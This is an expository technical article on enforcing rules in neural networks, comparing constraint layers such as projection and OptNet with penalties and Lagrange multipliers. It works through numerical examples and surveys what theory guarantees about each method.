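# Hard Constraints Built into Neural Networks Compared with Soft Penalties in Training

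## Two ways to make a neural network obey a rule

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as a camera image or a question in English, through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns* (Rudolph, Kurz and Rakitsch, 2024) describes the usual way to set the weights, which is called training. An engineer picks a loss function, which measures how far an output is from the desired one, and averages it over a set of examples. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes the weights a little at a time in a direction that lowers that average. The direction comes from the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight.

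Training a neural network to minimize average loss doesn't forbid any particular output. A low average loss means only that outputs on the training examples are mostly close to the desired ones. But many uses come with a rule. For example, flows in a power grid have to balance, a planned path must not run through a wall, and a reply to another program must be in a format that program can read. Engineers can use a hard constraint, which builds the rule into the computation that produces the output so that no setting of the weights can break it. Or they can use a soft penalty, a term added to the training loss that raises it when an output breaks the rule.

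A constraint can be written as an inequality g(x, y) ≤ 0 or an equation h(x, y) = 0, where x is the input and y is the output. The violation is the amount by which an output breaks the constraint, which is max(g, 0) for an inequality and |h| for an equation. The feasible set contains every output with zero violation. It can change with the input. In path planning, for example, a different arrangement of obstacles allows a different set of paths. *Only Project Once* (Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge, 2026) uses these definitions, and uses "backbone" for the ordinary network whose raw output a later step may correct.

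### An example with two numbers

Suppose a network divides a shared capacity between two users, and the sum of their shares must not exceed 1. For some input, the backbone outputs r = (0.9, 0.6), which sums to 1.5, so the violation is 0.5.

One remedy is projection, which replaces r with the closest point in the feasible set. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that covers this case. When r violates a linear rule Ay ≤ b, the corrected output is r − A⁺(Ar − b), where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, a generalization of the inverse to matrices that are not square. Here A is the row (1, 1), b is 1 and A⁺ is the column (½, ½). The excess Ar − b is 0.5, so the correction subtracts 0.25 from each share and changes r from (0.9, 0.6) to (0.65, 0.35).

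That point lies 0.354 away from r. Scaling both shares down in proportion would give (0.6, 0.4), which is also feasible but slightly further off, at 0.361. Taking the whole excess from the second user would give (0.9, 0.1), at a distance of 0.5. Had r been feasible to begin with, projection would have returned it unchanged. Nothing in the calculation reflects which user needs the capacity more, because distance is the only thing it measures. (The full method of Zhao and colleagues adds a trainable term that can slide the output along the line y₁ + y₂ = 1, for just this reason.)

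A penalty works by compromise. Take the y that minimizes

‖y − r‖² + ρ · max(0, y₁ + y₂ − 1)²

where ρ is a positive weight. The first term grows with the distance from r, the second with the violation. The minimum lies on the segment between (0.9, 0.6) and (0.65, 0.35), nearer to the feasible end for larger ρ, but short of it for every finite ρ.

This still makes the soft penalty look better than it is, because in practice the penalty acts on the network's weights and not directly on an output. Training minimizes the data loss plus ρ times the violations it finds, a method that *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) calls the "de facto default" for constraints in deep learning. The penalty no longer applies once training ends, so if the finished network outputs (0.9, 0.6) for a new input, the user gets that output uncorrected. The penalty also doesn't cover inputs that training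 never visited. In one experiment in the same paper, a network had to fit a monotone curve, and the penalty checked the slope on a fixed grid of points. The penalty fell to zero, but violations persisted between the grid points.

### When each method acts

The methods differ in when they act. Fixed penalties and Lagrange multipliers act only during training. Lagrange multipliers are penalty weights that an algorithm raises while the network violates the constraint and lowers when the network satisfies it with room to spare. This avoids having to guess the penalty weight ρ in advance, but neither method checks the network's output in use.

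The vocabulary in the literature can mislead here. Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017), in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, trained a network to locate 17 joints of the human body in three dimensions from a single image. By "hard" they meant that the training algorithm solved a constrained problem, with multipliers, instead of minimizing a weighted sum. For a new image their network had no enforcement step at all, so in the sense of the word that matters for guarantees, theirs was a training method like any other penalty. (It also did no better than plain soft penalties, which they reported with some surprise.)

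In correction after training, the network trains without the repair step, and a separate step moves each output into the feasible set when the network is used. Roboticists call such a step a safety filter. In *DiffSlack*, Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026) grant that it can enforce safety in deployment but point out that training evaluated the raw output, whereas the vehicle or robot carries out the corrected one.

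A constraint layer removes the mismatch by applying the correction inside the network during training as well. Suppose the desired output in the example is (0.8, 0.2). The layer turns (0.9, 0.6) into (0.65, 0.35), and the loss measures the error in that corrected point. Gradients pass back through the projection to the backbone, which can shift its raw output to, for example, (1.1, 0.5). The excess is now 0.6, so the layer subtracts 0.3 from each share and produces exactly (0.8, 0.2). The raw output breaks the rule by more than before, but this does no harm because only the corrected output is used.

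Aebersold and colleagues ran a fairly clean test of how much it matters whether training takes the repair into account. They used six synthetic problems, each with a best possible objective value of 0. They compared a network trained with adaptive penalties but no repair with their own method, which takes one repair step per training iteration and uses the remaining violation to set the penalty weights. Their method passes no gradients through the repair, so it sits somewhere between a multiplier method and a constraint layer. After training, both used the same repair procedure and reached essentially 100% feasibility. On a problem with two nonlinearly coupled blocks of variables, the network trained without repair averaged an objective of 19.47, while the repair-aware one averaged 0.00. That one problem accounts for nearly all of the difference in the averages across the six, though. The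 network trained without repair also scored 0.00 on two of the problems, and in one of those the feasible set is a single point for each input, so any successful repair gives the optimal solution.

Constrained decoding is used with language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a program blocks every token that would make a valid output impossible. The model is usually trained without this constraint, which is applied only when the model generates text.

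| Method | In training | In use | Assurance for a single output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Adds a cost for violations, with a preset weight | Nothing | None |
| Lagrange multipliers | Adds a cost whose weight follows the violations | Nothing | None |
| Correction after training | Nothing | Moves the output into the feasible set | The rule holds, if the correction succeeds |
| Constraint layer | Corrects the output and passes gradients through the correction | Applies the same correction | The rule holds, if the correction succeeds |
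| Constrained decoding | Usually nothing | Blocks tokens that rule out a valid text | A finished text has the required form |

The "if" in the last column matters because methods differ in what they guarantee. Zhao and colleagues grade the guarantees of existing methods as none, asymptotic or always. They use "always" for layers with a closed formula, like the one that gave (0.65, 0.35), and "asymptotic" for methods that repeat a correction step, with a violation that shrinks towards zero as the steps accumulate. A real program must stop after a finite number of steps, so some violation can remain. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) present a projection layer of this second kind in *Πnet* and accept a violation of up to 0.001 in their benchmarks, so by their standard a sum of 1.001 would pass. All of these layers also assume that the feasible set is not empty. If a second rule gave each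 user at least 0.6, no output could satisfy both rules.

### Rules for each output and rules for the average

So far the rule has applied to each output separately, which makes it a pointwise constraint. Other rules apply to a whole collection of outputs. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) ask a language model for texts that are all about sports, half of which mention a female character. The sports rule is pointwise because a single text can break it, whereas only the collection as a whole can break the rule about female characters.

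For the sports rule alone, the best target is the distribution that satisfies the rule and is closest to the original model, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This target is a filter that sets the probability of every text that fails the test to zero and rescales the rest. A filter cannot enforce the rule about female characters, which requires half of the texts to mention one. The solution instead multiplies the probability of each text that mentions a female character by the same factor, e^λ, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier that an algorithm tunes until the share reaches one half.

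Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, set out the forms that such requirements take for language models. In the notation above they are:

- pointwise (their word is "uniform"): g(x, y) ≤ 0 for every input x and output y;
- average: the mean of g(x, y) over the distribution is at most 0;
- chance: g(x, y) ≤ 0 with probability at least 1 − ε.

A pointwise constraint implies the average one, but not vice versa. In the running example, a network whose outputs add up to 1.5 for half the inputs and 0.5 for the rest meets the limit of 1 on average but not on every input. A chance constraint is also an average constraint. "At most 1% of answers are harmful" requires the mean of an indicator, equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, to be at most 0.01, but it does not limit how harmful those answers are.

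A constraint on an average can hold even when some individual cases fail badly. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) give a two-line proof of this in *Beyond Average Safety*. They measure how much fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model, degrades the model's behaviour on each of a set of safety prompts. Suppose the mean degradation may not exceed 0.05, and anything above 0.9 is unacceptable. If 5% of the prompts degrade by 1 and the rest not at all, the mean is 0.05, so the constraint holds even though one prompt in twenty is a serious failure. The same construction works whenever the share of failures times the failure threshold is below the limit on the mean.

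Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) note in *Everywhere Learning* that the failures can also fill a whole region of inputs, such as one group of users. The problem is worse with several constraints, because one region can violate the first rule and another the second, so every rule holds on average but no region satisfies them all.

Researchers sometimes enforce a rule only on average, partly because training can handle an average constraint. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) wanted a language model to be as helpful as possible while every answer to every prompt stayed harmless. They judged this pointwise constraint hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a bound on the expected cost, which they could handle with one multiplier. Training can also target the pointwise constraint. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) give a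 plain penalty one fixed weight, an average constraint one adjustable multiplier, and a pointwise constraint a separate multiplier for each training sample. These separate multipliers can grow on the samples where the rule is hardest to satisfy.

A pointwise constraint is not necessarily a hard one. Boero and colleagues define learning a pointwise constraint from data as training a network to satisfy it with probability at least 1 − ε on new inputs from the same distribution. This statistical requirement does not cover inputs from other distributions. A constraint layer does not need such a requirement, because it computes the correction separately for each input.

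The layer is also limited because it handles one output at a time, so it has nothing to compute for the rule about female characters. A filter that stopped every harmful answer, however, would more than satisfy the 1% rule. That filter would need a program that can recognize harmful answers. Without one, developers can only aim for the 1% figure in training and estimate the actual rate from a sample of answers.

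### Whether the rule holds, whether the output is good, whether the rule is right

When a network is reported to satisfy its constraints 100% of the time, this means that the violation, under the definition used, was always zero or within tolerance, though readers may well infer more from the figure.

Grontas and colleagues describe constraints as prescribing the required behaviour and the objective as prescribing the desired behaviour, and they score the two separately. They count a problem as solved only if the answer's constraint violation is at most 0.001 and its objective is within 5% of what a conventional solver achieves. Either score alone would mislead. An infeasible answer can beat the best feasible one on the objective, as (0.9, 0.6) does by giving the two users more than any legal division could, while (0, 0) is feasible but gives neither user anything. Dai and colleagues similarly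 point out that a language model that refuses to answer can count as safe without being helpful.

A hard constraint enforces the rule as written, even if that rule is wrong. If the real capacity in the example is 0.9 and someone typed 1, the projection still returns (0.65, 0.35) and the violation of the written rule is still zero, but the system is overloaded by 0.1.

One limitation of every repair method, according to Aebersold and colleagues, is that feasibility is relative to the program that evaluates the constraints. Their method reached 100% feasibility in an aircraft-design test, but the program included learned approximations of the structural and aerodynamic calculations, so the result shows only that the designs satisfied those approximations. Dai and colleagues used a rule that was itself learned. Crowdworkers labelled answers against 14 categories of harm, and a second network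 learned to predict their judgements. An answer counted as harmless under the constraint if that network scored it zero or below.

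## What theory says about penalties and Lagrange multipliers

Since penalties and Lagrange multipliers act only during training, how well a network obeys its rule depends a good deal on the exact expression that training minimizes. Write f for the objective, which training should make small, and g ≤ 0 for the constraint, as before. In the example with two users, f(y) = ‖y − r‖² with r = (0.9, 0.6), and g(y) = y₁ + y₂ − 1. Three expressions with a fixed weight ρ are common:

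- the weighted sum, f + ρg
- the quadratic penalty, f + ρ · max(0, g)²
- the exact penalty, f + ρ · max(0, g)

People call all three "penalties", but they behave very differently. The table gives the total y₁ + y₂ at the minimum for each one, compared with the limit of 1.

| Weight ρ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 | −8.5 | −98.5 |
| Quadratic penalty | 1.333 | 1.25 | 1.167 | 1.024 | 1.0025 |
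| Exact penalty | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the weighted sum, the penalty term keeps decreasing after the rule is satisfied, because g goes on falling below zero. The total comes out at 1.5 − ρ, so only a weight of exactly 0.5 meets the limit without wasting capacity. The quadratic penalty leaves a violation of 0.5/(1 + 2ρ), which is 0.167, 0.024 and 0.0025 for weights of 1, 10 and 100. The violation never reaches zero, because the penalty's slope shrinks to zero with it, while the objective still decreases towards r. The exact penalty keeps its full slope ρ up to the limit, so any weight of 0.5 or more gives the correct answer. However, its gradient jumps at the limit, and gradient descent with a fixed step size tends to jitter there.

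Penalties have another problem when there are several rules. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Deep Networks* that a penalty on the violation has zero gradient for any rule that currently holds. If the first rule holds and the second doesn't, a step that repairs the second can therefore break the first, and training can swing back and forth between them.

### Letting the algorithm find the weight

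The 0.5 in the first row of the table is the Lagrange multiplier of the example. Lagrangian training uses the same expression as the weighted sum, f + λg, but adjusts the weight λ as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · g(y))

The dual step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. With η = 0.5 and λ starting at 0, the first minimization gives a violation of 0.5, so λ rises to 0.25. The next gives a violation of 0.25, so λ rises to 0.375, then to 0.4375, and continues towards 0.5. Fully training a large neural network for each value of λ would take too much compute, so the usual algorithm, gradient descent-ascent, takes one gradient step on the network's weights, updates λ once, and repeats.

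The augmented Lagrangian combines the multiplier with the quadratic penalty. *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks* (2023) gives the version for equations, which adds a multiple of g² to f + λg. For an inequality, one way of writing it is

f + [max(0, λ + 2ρg)² − λ²] / (4ρ)

which equals f + λg + ρg² when the rule fails or only just holds, and stops pushing once the rule holds with room to spare. After each minimization, λ increases by 2ρ times the violation. With ρ = 10 the first round leaves a violation of 0.024, just as the quadratic penalty did. The second leaves 0.0011 and the third 0.00005, with ρ still at 10. The quadratic penalty alone would need a weight of about 4,600 to get that close.

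In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero and colleagues show that capping each training sample's multiplier at γ corresponds to an exact penalty of weight γ. In the running example, a cap of 0.3 would leave a violation of 0.2. They regard the cap as useful because it gives up the rule only on the few samples where obeying it worsens the objective most. When they fitted a polynomial to noisy points from a sine wave, with a limit on the error at every point, a cap of 1.3 relaxed the limit at a small fraction of the points and produced a smoother curve that generalized better.

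### A problem that no fixed weight solves

In the running example, some weight always gives the right answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that this holds for all convex problems, with the Lagrange multiplier as the weight. A problem is convex when the objective and the inequality constraints curve upwards, like a bowl, or are straight, and any equations are linear. Training a neural network is almost never a convex problem. They illustrate what can go wrong with the one-variable problem of minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε.

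With ε = 0.5, the constraint is sin x ≤ 0.5. Between 0 and π/2, sin x rises and cos x falls, so the best choice is the largest x allowed, π/6, where cos x is 0.866. Suppose we instead minimize the weighted sum cos x + ρ sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − ρ sin x, is negative throughout the range, so the minimum must be at one end. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and ρ at x = π/2. If ρ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If ρ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is well below the limit but cos x is at its largest. At ρ = 1 the two ends tie. The correct Lagrange multiplier is 0.577, so using it as the weight also puts the minimum at π/2.

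The reason is easier to see on a graph with cos x on the horizontal axis and sin x on the vertical axis. As x runs over its range, the point traces a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is the trade-off curve between objective and constraint. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and minimizing the sum moves that line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching the curve. Since the quarter circle bulges away from the origin, the line always makes its last contact at an end. In general, fixed weights reach only the parts of a trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, which is roughly the shape of a string pulled tight underneath it. An engineer can't easily check in advance whether the target lies in such a bulge, because that requires knowing the curve around the target, which means solving the constrained problem.

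Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalties on the violation from this criticism, and the example shows why they have to. With ε = 0.5, the exact penalty cos x + ρ · max(0, sin x − 0.5) has its global minimum at precisely π/6 for every ρ above 1.73. The weighted sum fails because it has no limit in it. It contains sin x but not the number 0.5, so it cannot distinguish a value just under the limit from one far below. (The exact penalty isn't foolproof either. The point π/2 remains a local minimum, and gradient descent that starts close to it will stay there.)

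### Why multipliers oscillate, and how damping helps

Plain gradient descent-ascent, which adjusts the multiplier during training, also fails on this example. With λ at its correct value of 0.577, cos x + λ sin x has its maximum at the solution, x = π/6, so gradient descent moves x away from it. If x rises above the limit, λ grows until it drives x back down. By then λ is too large, so x falls well below the limit, λ shrinks, and the cycle repeats. Ramirez and colleagues found that, depending on ε, x either oscillated around the solution without settling or got stuck at one end of the range.

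Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, trace such cycles to the way the multiplier remembers. Each update adds the current violation to a running total, so after a long spell of violations λ is large, and it stays large for some time after the network has begun to comply. Engineers who design thermostats and cruise controls know this as integral control, and they know that it overshoots. Their standard remedy is PI control, short for proportional-integral, which adds a term that depends only on the present error:

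λ = η · (sum of all violations so far) + κ · (current violation)

The second term shrinks as soon as the violation does, which counteracts the continued growth of the running total. Momentum, the usual way to speed up training, continues a multiplier's past movement and so tends to make overshooting worse. Sohrabi and colleagues tested this by training a support vector machine, a classical classifier whose correct multipliers are known. After each method was tuned, only their variant of PI control converged to the correct multipliers. All the methods still classified the training data perfectly, so the wrong multipliers did no visible harm on that task.

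In the cosine example, the curvature of cos x + λ sin x at the solution is −1.15. The proportional term used for damping adds κ times the squared slope of the constraint, or 0.75κ. Once κ exceeds about 1.54, the total is positive and the solution changes from a local maximum to a local minimum. Ramirez and colleagues used κ = 12 and recovered the exact solution at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

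The quadratic term of the augmented Lagrangian adds curvature in this way. In *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove that PI control is closely related to the augmented Lagrangian method. When the constraints are equations, the two methods move the network's weights through the same sequence of points, given matched settings and starting values. For inequalities the paths differ, but under standard regularity conditions both methods settle at the same solutions. This matters because researchers had used PI control for its empirical results, while the augmented Lagrangian method had decades of theory showing that, with a large enough penalty, it converges to any well-behaved local solution from a nearby start. The equivalence requires a single gradient step between multiplier updates. With several steps,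 PI control goes back to descending the undamped function, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien then recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly.

Neither method removes the need for tuning. The damping must exceed a threshold that depends on the unknown solution. If the damping is much too large, the problem becomes ill-conditioned (very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others), and gradient descent becomes very slow. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, say that settings for such controllers seldom carry over from one reinforcement-learning task to another. They add a running estimate of other disturbances to the violation, such as noise and the changing policy, and subtract their effect. In their tests, this cut the rate of violations by up to 74%.

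These instabilities probably explain some of the earlier poor results with multipliers. Besides the body-pose study by Márquez-Neila and colleagues, Kervadec and colleagues cite work on image segmentation in which a simple quadratic penalty did much better than a Lagrangian method. They partly attribute this to multipliers that stay positive after the rule is satisfied, so that training keeps sacrificing accuracy for more compliance than the rule requires.

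### Tuning a weight or tuning a step size

Ramirez and colleagues also make a practical argument about tuning. The weight in a weighted sum determines which limit training ends up at, so a bad weight means solving a different problem from the intended one. A dual step size affects how fast training approaches the stated limit, so a bad step size gives a poor solution but doesn't change the problem.

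They tested this on a small classification task with 400 points in the plane, split evenly between two classes. The classifier's average predicted probability for class 0 had to be at least 70%. Since only half the points belong to that class, the constraint conflicts with accuracy. They tried the same 20 values, zero and 19 from 0.0001 to 100, both as penalty weights and as dual step sizes. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average to the 70% target, with an accuracy of 84%. The other five were the smallest. Zero switches the constraint off, and the remaining four changed the multiplier too slowly to reach the target in time. None of the weights brought the average to 70%. The 14 smallest gave averages between 50% and 54%, and the other six gave 75% or more. The closest, a weight of 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%.

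A footnote acknowledges that a finer sweep might well find a weight between 1 and 2.15 that works. The successful Lagrangian runs all ended with a multiplier close to 1.83, which suggests where to look. The sweep therefore shows that the usable range of weights is narrow, not that it is empty, as in the cosine example. It also compares multipliers only with the weighted sum. By the reasoning above, an exact penalty with any weight comfortably over 1.83 should have reached the target as well.

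In a second experiment, a network that recognizes handwritten digits had to use at most half of its connections. The penalty was a weight times the share of connections still in use. Ramirez and colleagues searched for the right weight by bisection on a logarithmic scale, with a full training run for each trial. The first two runs left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections in use. Five more gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, which was within their one-point tolerance. Gallego-Posada and colleagues, whose search they replicated, had already shown that a multiplier method can reach the target in one run.

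Needing one run instead of seven is a real saving, but a poorly chosen penalty weight did little harm in this case. The sixth run kept 46.9% of the connections, which already met the 50% limit, while the seventh was slightly over it. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run, even the one that kept only a quarter of the connections, so removing more than necessary had almost no effect on it. A harder task would better test the claim that a badly chosen weight hurts performance.

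The multipliers add little computation. The median training time rose by 5.2% on the classification task, from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds, and by 1.6% on the digit task, from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes. Both differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

Ramirez and colleagues respond to five objections. They accept the first, that many quantities are preferences with no natural threshold, and recommend penalties for those. The second is that fixed weights are convenient, and they reply that multipliers fit into the same training pipeline. The third is that fixed weights are often good enough, and they reply that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. The fourth is that constrained problems are hard to solve. They concede that small random batches of data give only noisy estimates of the violation, that training may oscillate or diverge, and that the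 remedies add their own settings. But they argue that the weighted sum is just as noisy and non-convex, and that it moves the difficulty into choosing the weight. The fifth is that a rule satisfied on the training data may fail on new data, which they say applies equally to penalties.

They also make an argument about accountability that doesn't depend on experiments. A stated limit is a claim about the network that others can check, and loosening it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also loosens the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. This is a good reason to write the limit down and report any violation. A team using penalties could do that too, though the method doesn't require it.

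### What carries over to new data

Training sees only a sample of the inputs the network will meet. For ordinary training, learning theory gives conditions under which a low average loss on the sample implies a low average loss on new inputs from the same source. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, note that when the loss includes a penalty, this result covers only the combined total. The total can be low on new data while the rule fails. They therefore define a stronger standard, known as PACC, the last C standing for "constrained". For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, enough training samples must yield, with probability at least 1 − δ, a network that meets three conditions on the distribution the samples came from:

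- its average loss is within ε of the best that any network obeying the rules could achieve;
- it exceeds each limit on an average by at most ε;
- it satisfies each pointwise constraint except on a set of inputs with probability at most ε.

Learning with constraints requires a number of samples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where ε is the tolerance and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the family of networks can fit. Ordinary learning needs the same order of magnitude, so the constraints do not change it. Halving the tolerance takes four times the data. But the formula is not a practical guide for large networks. With d at one million and a tolerance of 1%, the ratio is ten billion, which must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant.

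The theorem also assumes that training solves the constrained problem on the sample exactly, which no one can guarantee for a neural network. For a more practical method, Chamon and Ribeiro turn to the dual problem: for each λ, find the smallest possible value of f + λg, then choose the λ that makes this value as large as possible. The result is at most the true constrained optimum, and the difference between them is called the duality gap. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, the best dual value is 0.5, at λ = 1, while the true optimum is 0.866. Chamon and Ribeiro show that the gap is small if the losses are convex in the network's output and the family of networks is rich enough to approximate every function in some convex class. Even then, a fixed error in the objective remains, however much data is used. The guarantee also requires a nearly complete minimization for each update of the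 multipliers. In their experiments, they instead alternated between updating the network and updating the multipliers, which the theorem doesn't cover, and they report good results.

Later work has tried to remove the fixed error. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, prove that the augmented Lagrangian closes the duality gap and meets the full PACC standard. Their assumptions include smooth losses and networks, and hard-to-verify conditions on slopes and curvatures at the solution. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, object to those conditions and to the extra penalty setting. They prove that the plain Lagrangian has no duality gap over certain very rich families of functions, but these are kernel methods, not neural networks.

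Even a zero gap would not show that the network returned by training obeys the rules. Rahimi and colleagues point out that when the losses themselves are non-convex, as error rates and many fairness measures are, solving the dual problem guarantees only an average of constraint values over several candidate solutions. In the cosine example, both x = 0 and x = π/2 minimize the Lagrangian at λ = 1. Choosing between them by a coin toss gives an average sin x of 0.5, exactly the limit, and an average cos x of 0.5, better than the true optimum. But x = π/2 exceeds the limit by 0.5, while x = 0 falls 0.5 below it. Some older methods return a random mixture of networks for this reason, and their guarantee applies to the mixture.

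Even a full PACC guarantee allows some failures. Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without a constraint, about 8% of its predictions on test data changed when they switched the person's recorded gender. With a pointwise constraint on such changes, the network was insensitive to gender for more than 99% of the test set. This kind of guarantee limits how many people's predictions can still violate the constraint, without identifying those people.

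An example in *Everywhere Learning*, by Boero and colleagues, shows how bad the remainder can be. A number θ should be as close to 1 as possible but must not exceed any x that could occur, where x lies between 0 and 1. Values arbitrarily close to 0 can occur, so the correct answer is θ = 0. Training on N samples instead returns the smallest x among them. The share of new inputs that break the rule is then about 1/N, whatever the distribution, but the size of the worst violation depends on the distribution. If x is spread evenly, the worst violation also shrinks like 1/N, to around one millionth after a million samples. If values near 0 are extremely rare, it can shrink as slowly as 1/log N and still be around 0.07 after a million samples. And if rare values of x become common in use, the share of failures can be far larger than 1/N.

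## How a differentiable optimization layer works and what is proved about it

Unlike a penalty or a multiplier, a constraint layer still corrects each output when the network is in use. Ordinary networks already contain such layers for very simple constraints. Min and Azizan (2024) point out in *HardNet* that a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is a projection onto the nonnegative numbers, and that a softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For most feasible sets, though, no formula gives the point closest to the backbone's raw output. The layer then has to run a solver, and training requires computing how the solver's answer changes with that output.

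One way to differentiate through a solver is unrolling, in which the program records every step of the solver and passes gradients back through all of them. Memory use grows with each step. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) instead differentiates the conditions that the answer satisfies, regardless of how the solver reached it.

### Differentiating the solution instead of the solver

An OptNet layer outputs the solution z of a quadratic program (QP), a problem with a quadratic objective and linear rules:

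minimize ½ zᵀQz + qᵀz subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

Any of Q, q, A, b, G and h can depend on the previous layer. Projection is a special case, with Q the identity matrix and q = −r, because ½‖z − r‖² differs from ½zᵀz − rᵀz only by a constant. In the example with two users, G is the row (1, 1), h is 1, and there are no equations.

The solution of such a problem satisfies the KKT conditions, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. They involve a multiplier ν for each equation and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for each inequality:

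- Qz + q + Aᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0, so the pull of the objective and the push of the constraints balance;
- Az = b and Gz ≤ h, so z is feasible;
- λᵢ(Gz − h)ᵢ = 0 for each inequality i, so a constraint pushes only if z lies exactly on its limit.

For r = (0.9, 0.6) the solution is z = (0.65, 0.35) with λ = 0.25. (The multiplier was 0.5 before. The factor ½ in the objective halves it.)

Now let the raw output change by a small amount dr. The solution and the multiplier change by dz and dλ, and the conditions must still hold afterwards. This gives two equations:

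dz + dλ · (1, 1) = dr

λ(dz₁ + dz₂) + (z₁ + z₂ − 1) dλ = 0

The total is exactly 1 and λ is positive, so the second equation reduces to dz₁ + dz₂ = 0. Adding the two components of the first then gives dλ = ½(dr₁ + dr₂), and so dz₁ = ½(dr₁ − dr₂) and dz₂ = ½(dr₂ − dr₁). The Jacobian, the matrix that turns dr into dz, is

½ [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

This is implicit differentiation. For a general QP in which only q changes, the same reasoning leads to a larger linear system:

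Q dz + Gᵀdλ + Aᵀdν = −dq

λᵢ(G dz)ᵢ + (Gz − h)ᵢ dλᵢ = 0 for each inequality i

A dz = 0

Changes in the other quantities add terms only to the right-hand side of the system. Training needs only the Jacobian's product with the loss gradient, not the whole Jacobian, so the program solves the transposed system once, with the loss gradient on the right-hand side, and computes the gradients for all six quantities from the solution.

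Finding z takes most of the computing time. Amos and Kolter use an interior-point method, which factors a matrix at every iteration in time that grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints. Doubling the size of the problem therefore multiplies the work by about eight, compared with four for an ordinary layer. The backward pass reuses the last factorization, so it adds almost no time. Their solver took 0.18 seconds on a graphics processor for a batch of 128 problems with 100 variables and 100 inequalities each, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 4.7 seconds on an ordinary processor. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at somewhat under 1,000 dimensions.

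They prove that if Q is positive definite and the rows of A are linearly independent, the solution has a unique derivative for all problem data outside a set of measure zero. In the running example, the exceptions are raw outputs that lie exactly on the limit, such as (0.65, 0.35). There λ and z₁ + z₂ − 1 are both zero, so the second equation becomes 0 = 0 and the system has no unique solution. The derivative is ambiguous there because the layer cancels any increase in the total but lets a decrease through. *A Penalty Approach for Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (Linghu, Liu and Deng, 2026) gives the usual conditions that rule out this ambiguity. The binding constraints must be linearly independent, and each must have a positive multiplier.

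Yang, Gu and Yuan (2026) object in *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* that these conditions can easily fail in practice. A network's raw outputs can fall in a set of measure zero because they don't come from a smooth distribution. For example, a ReLU often outputs exactly zero, which is the boundary of the constraint y ≥ 0.

Since gradients also reach A and G, an OptNet layer can learn its own constraints. Amos and Kolter trained one on 9,000 solved 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles without giving it the rules. On 1,000 new puzzles, it did much better than a ten-layer convolutional network, which overfitted the training set. The learned rules aren't hard constraints in the sense used here, because the output satisfies whatever equations the weights currently encode, and those equations change with the weights. Learning constraints from scratch can also work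 badly. When the layer had to learn how to remove noise from a signal, a random start gave a test error of 53.3, against 29.8 for an ordinary network. When it started from a classical method with an error of 16.5, the layer reduced the error to 14.4.

### From quadratic programs to convex programs

OptNet's users had to pose their problem as a QP and write it in matrix form. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues removed both restrictions in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019), which introduced the software package cvxpylayers. Users write the problem in the modelling language CVXPY, much as they would on paper. The package accepts disciplined convex programs, which users build from a library of functions with known curvature, following rules that keep the whole problem convex. These programs can include constraints such as "the vector y has length at most 1", which no finite list of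 linear inequalities can express.

The package first translates the problem into a cone program:

minimize cᵀx subject to b − Ax ∈ K

Here K is a closed convex cone, a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. The solver finds x, and a last step extracts the variables the user asked for. Agrawal and colleagues restrict the language slightly so that A, b and c are always affine functions (linear plus a constant) of the problem's parameters. A user may not multiply two parameters p₁ and p₂, for example, but can introduce a variable s, write p₁s and add the constraint s = p₂. The translation is then a single multiplication by a sparse matrix, which the package computes once and stores. The chain rule combines the derivatives of the three steps, and only the solver needs implicit differentiation because the other two steps are affine.

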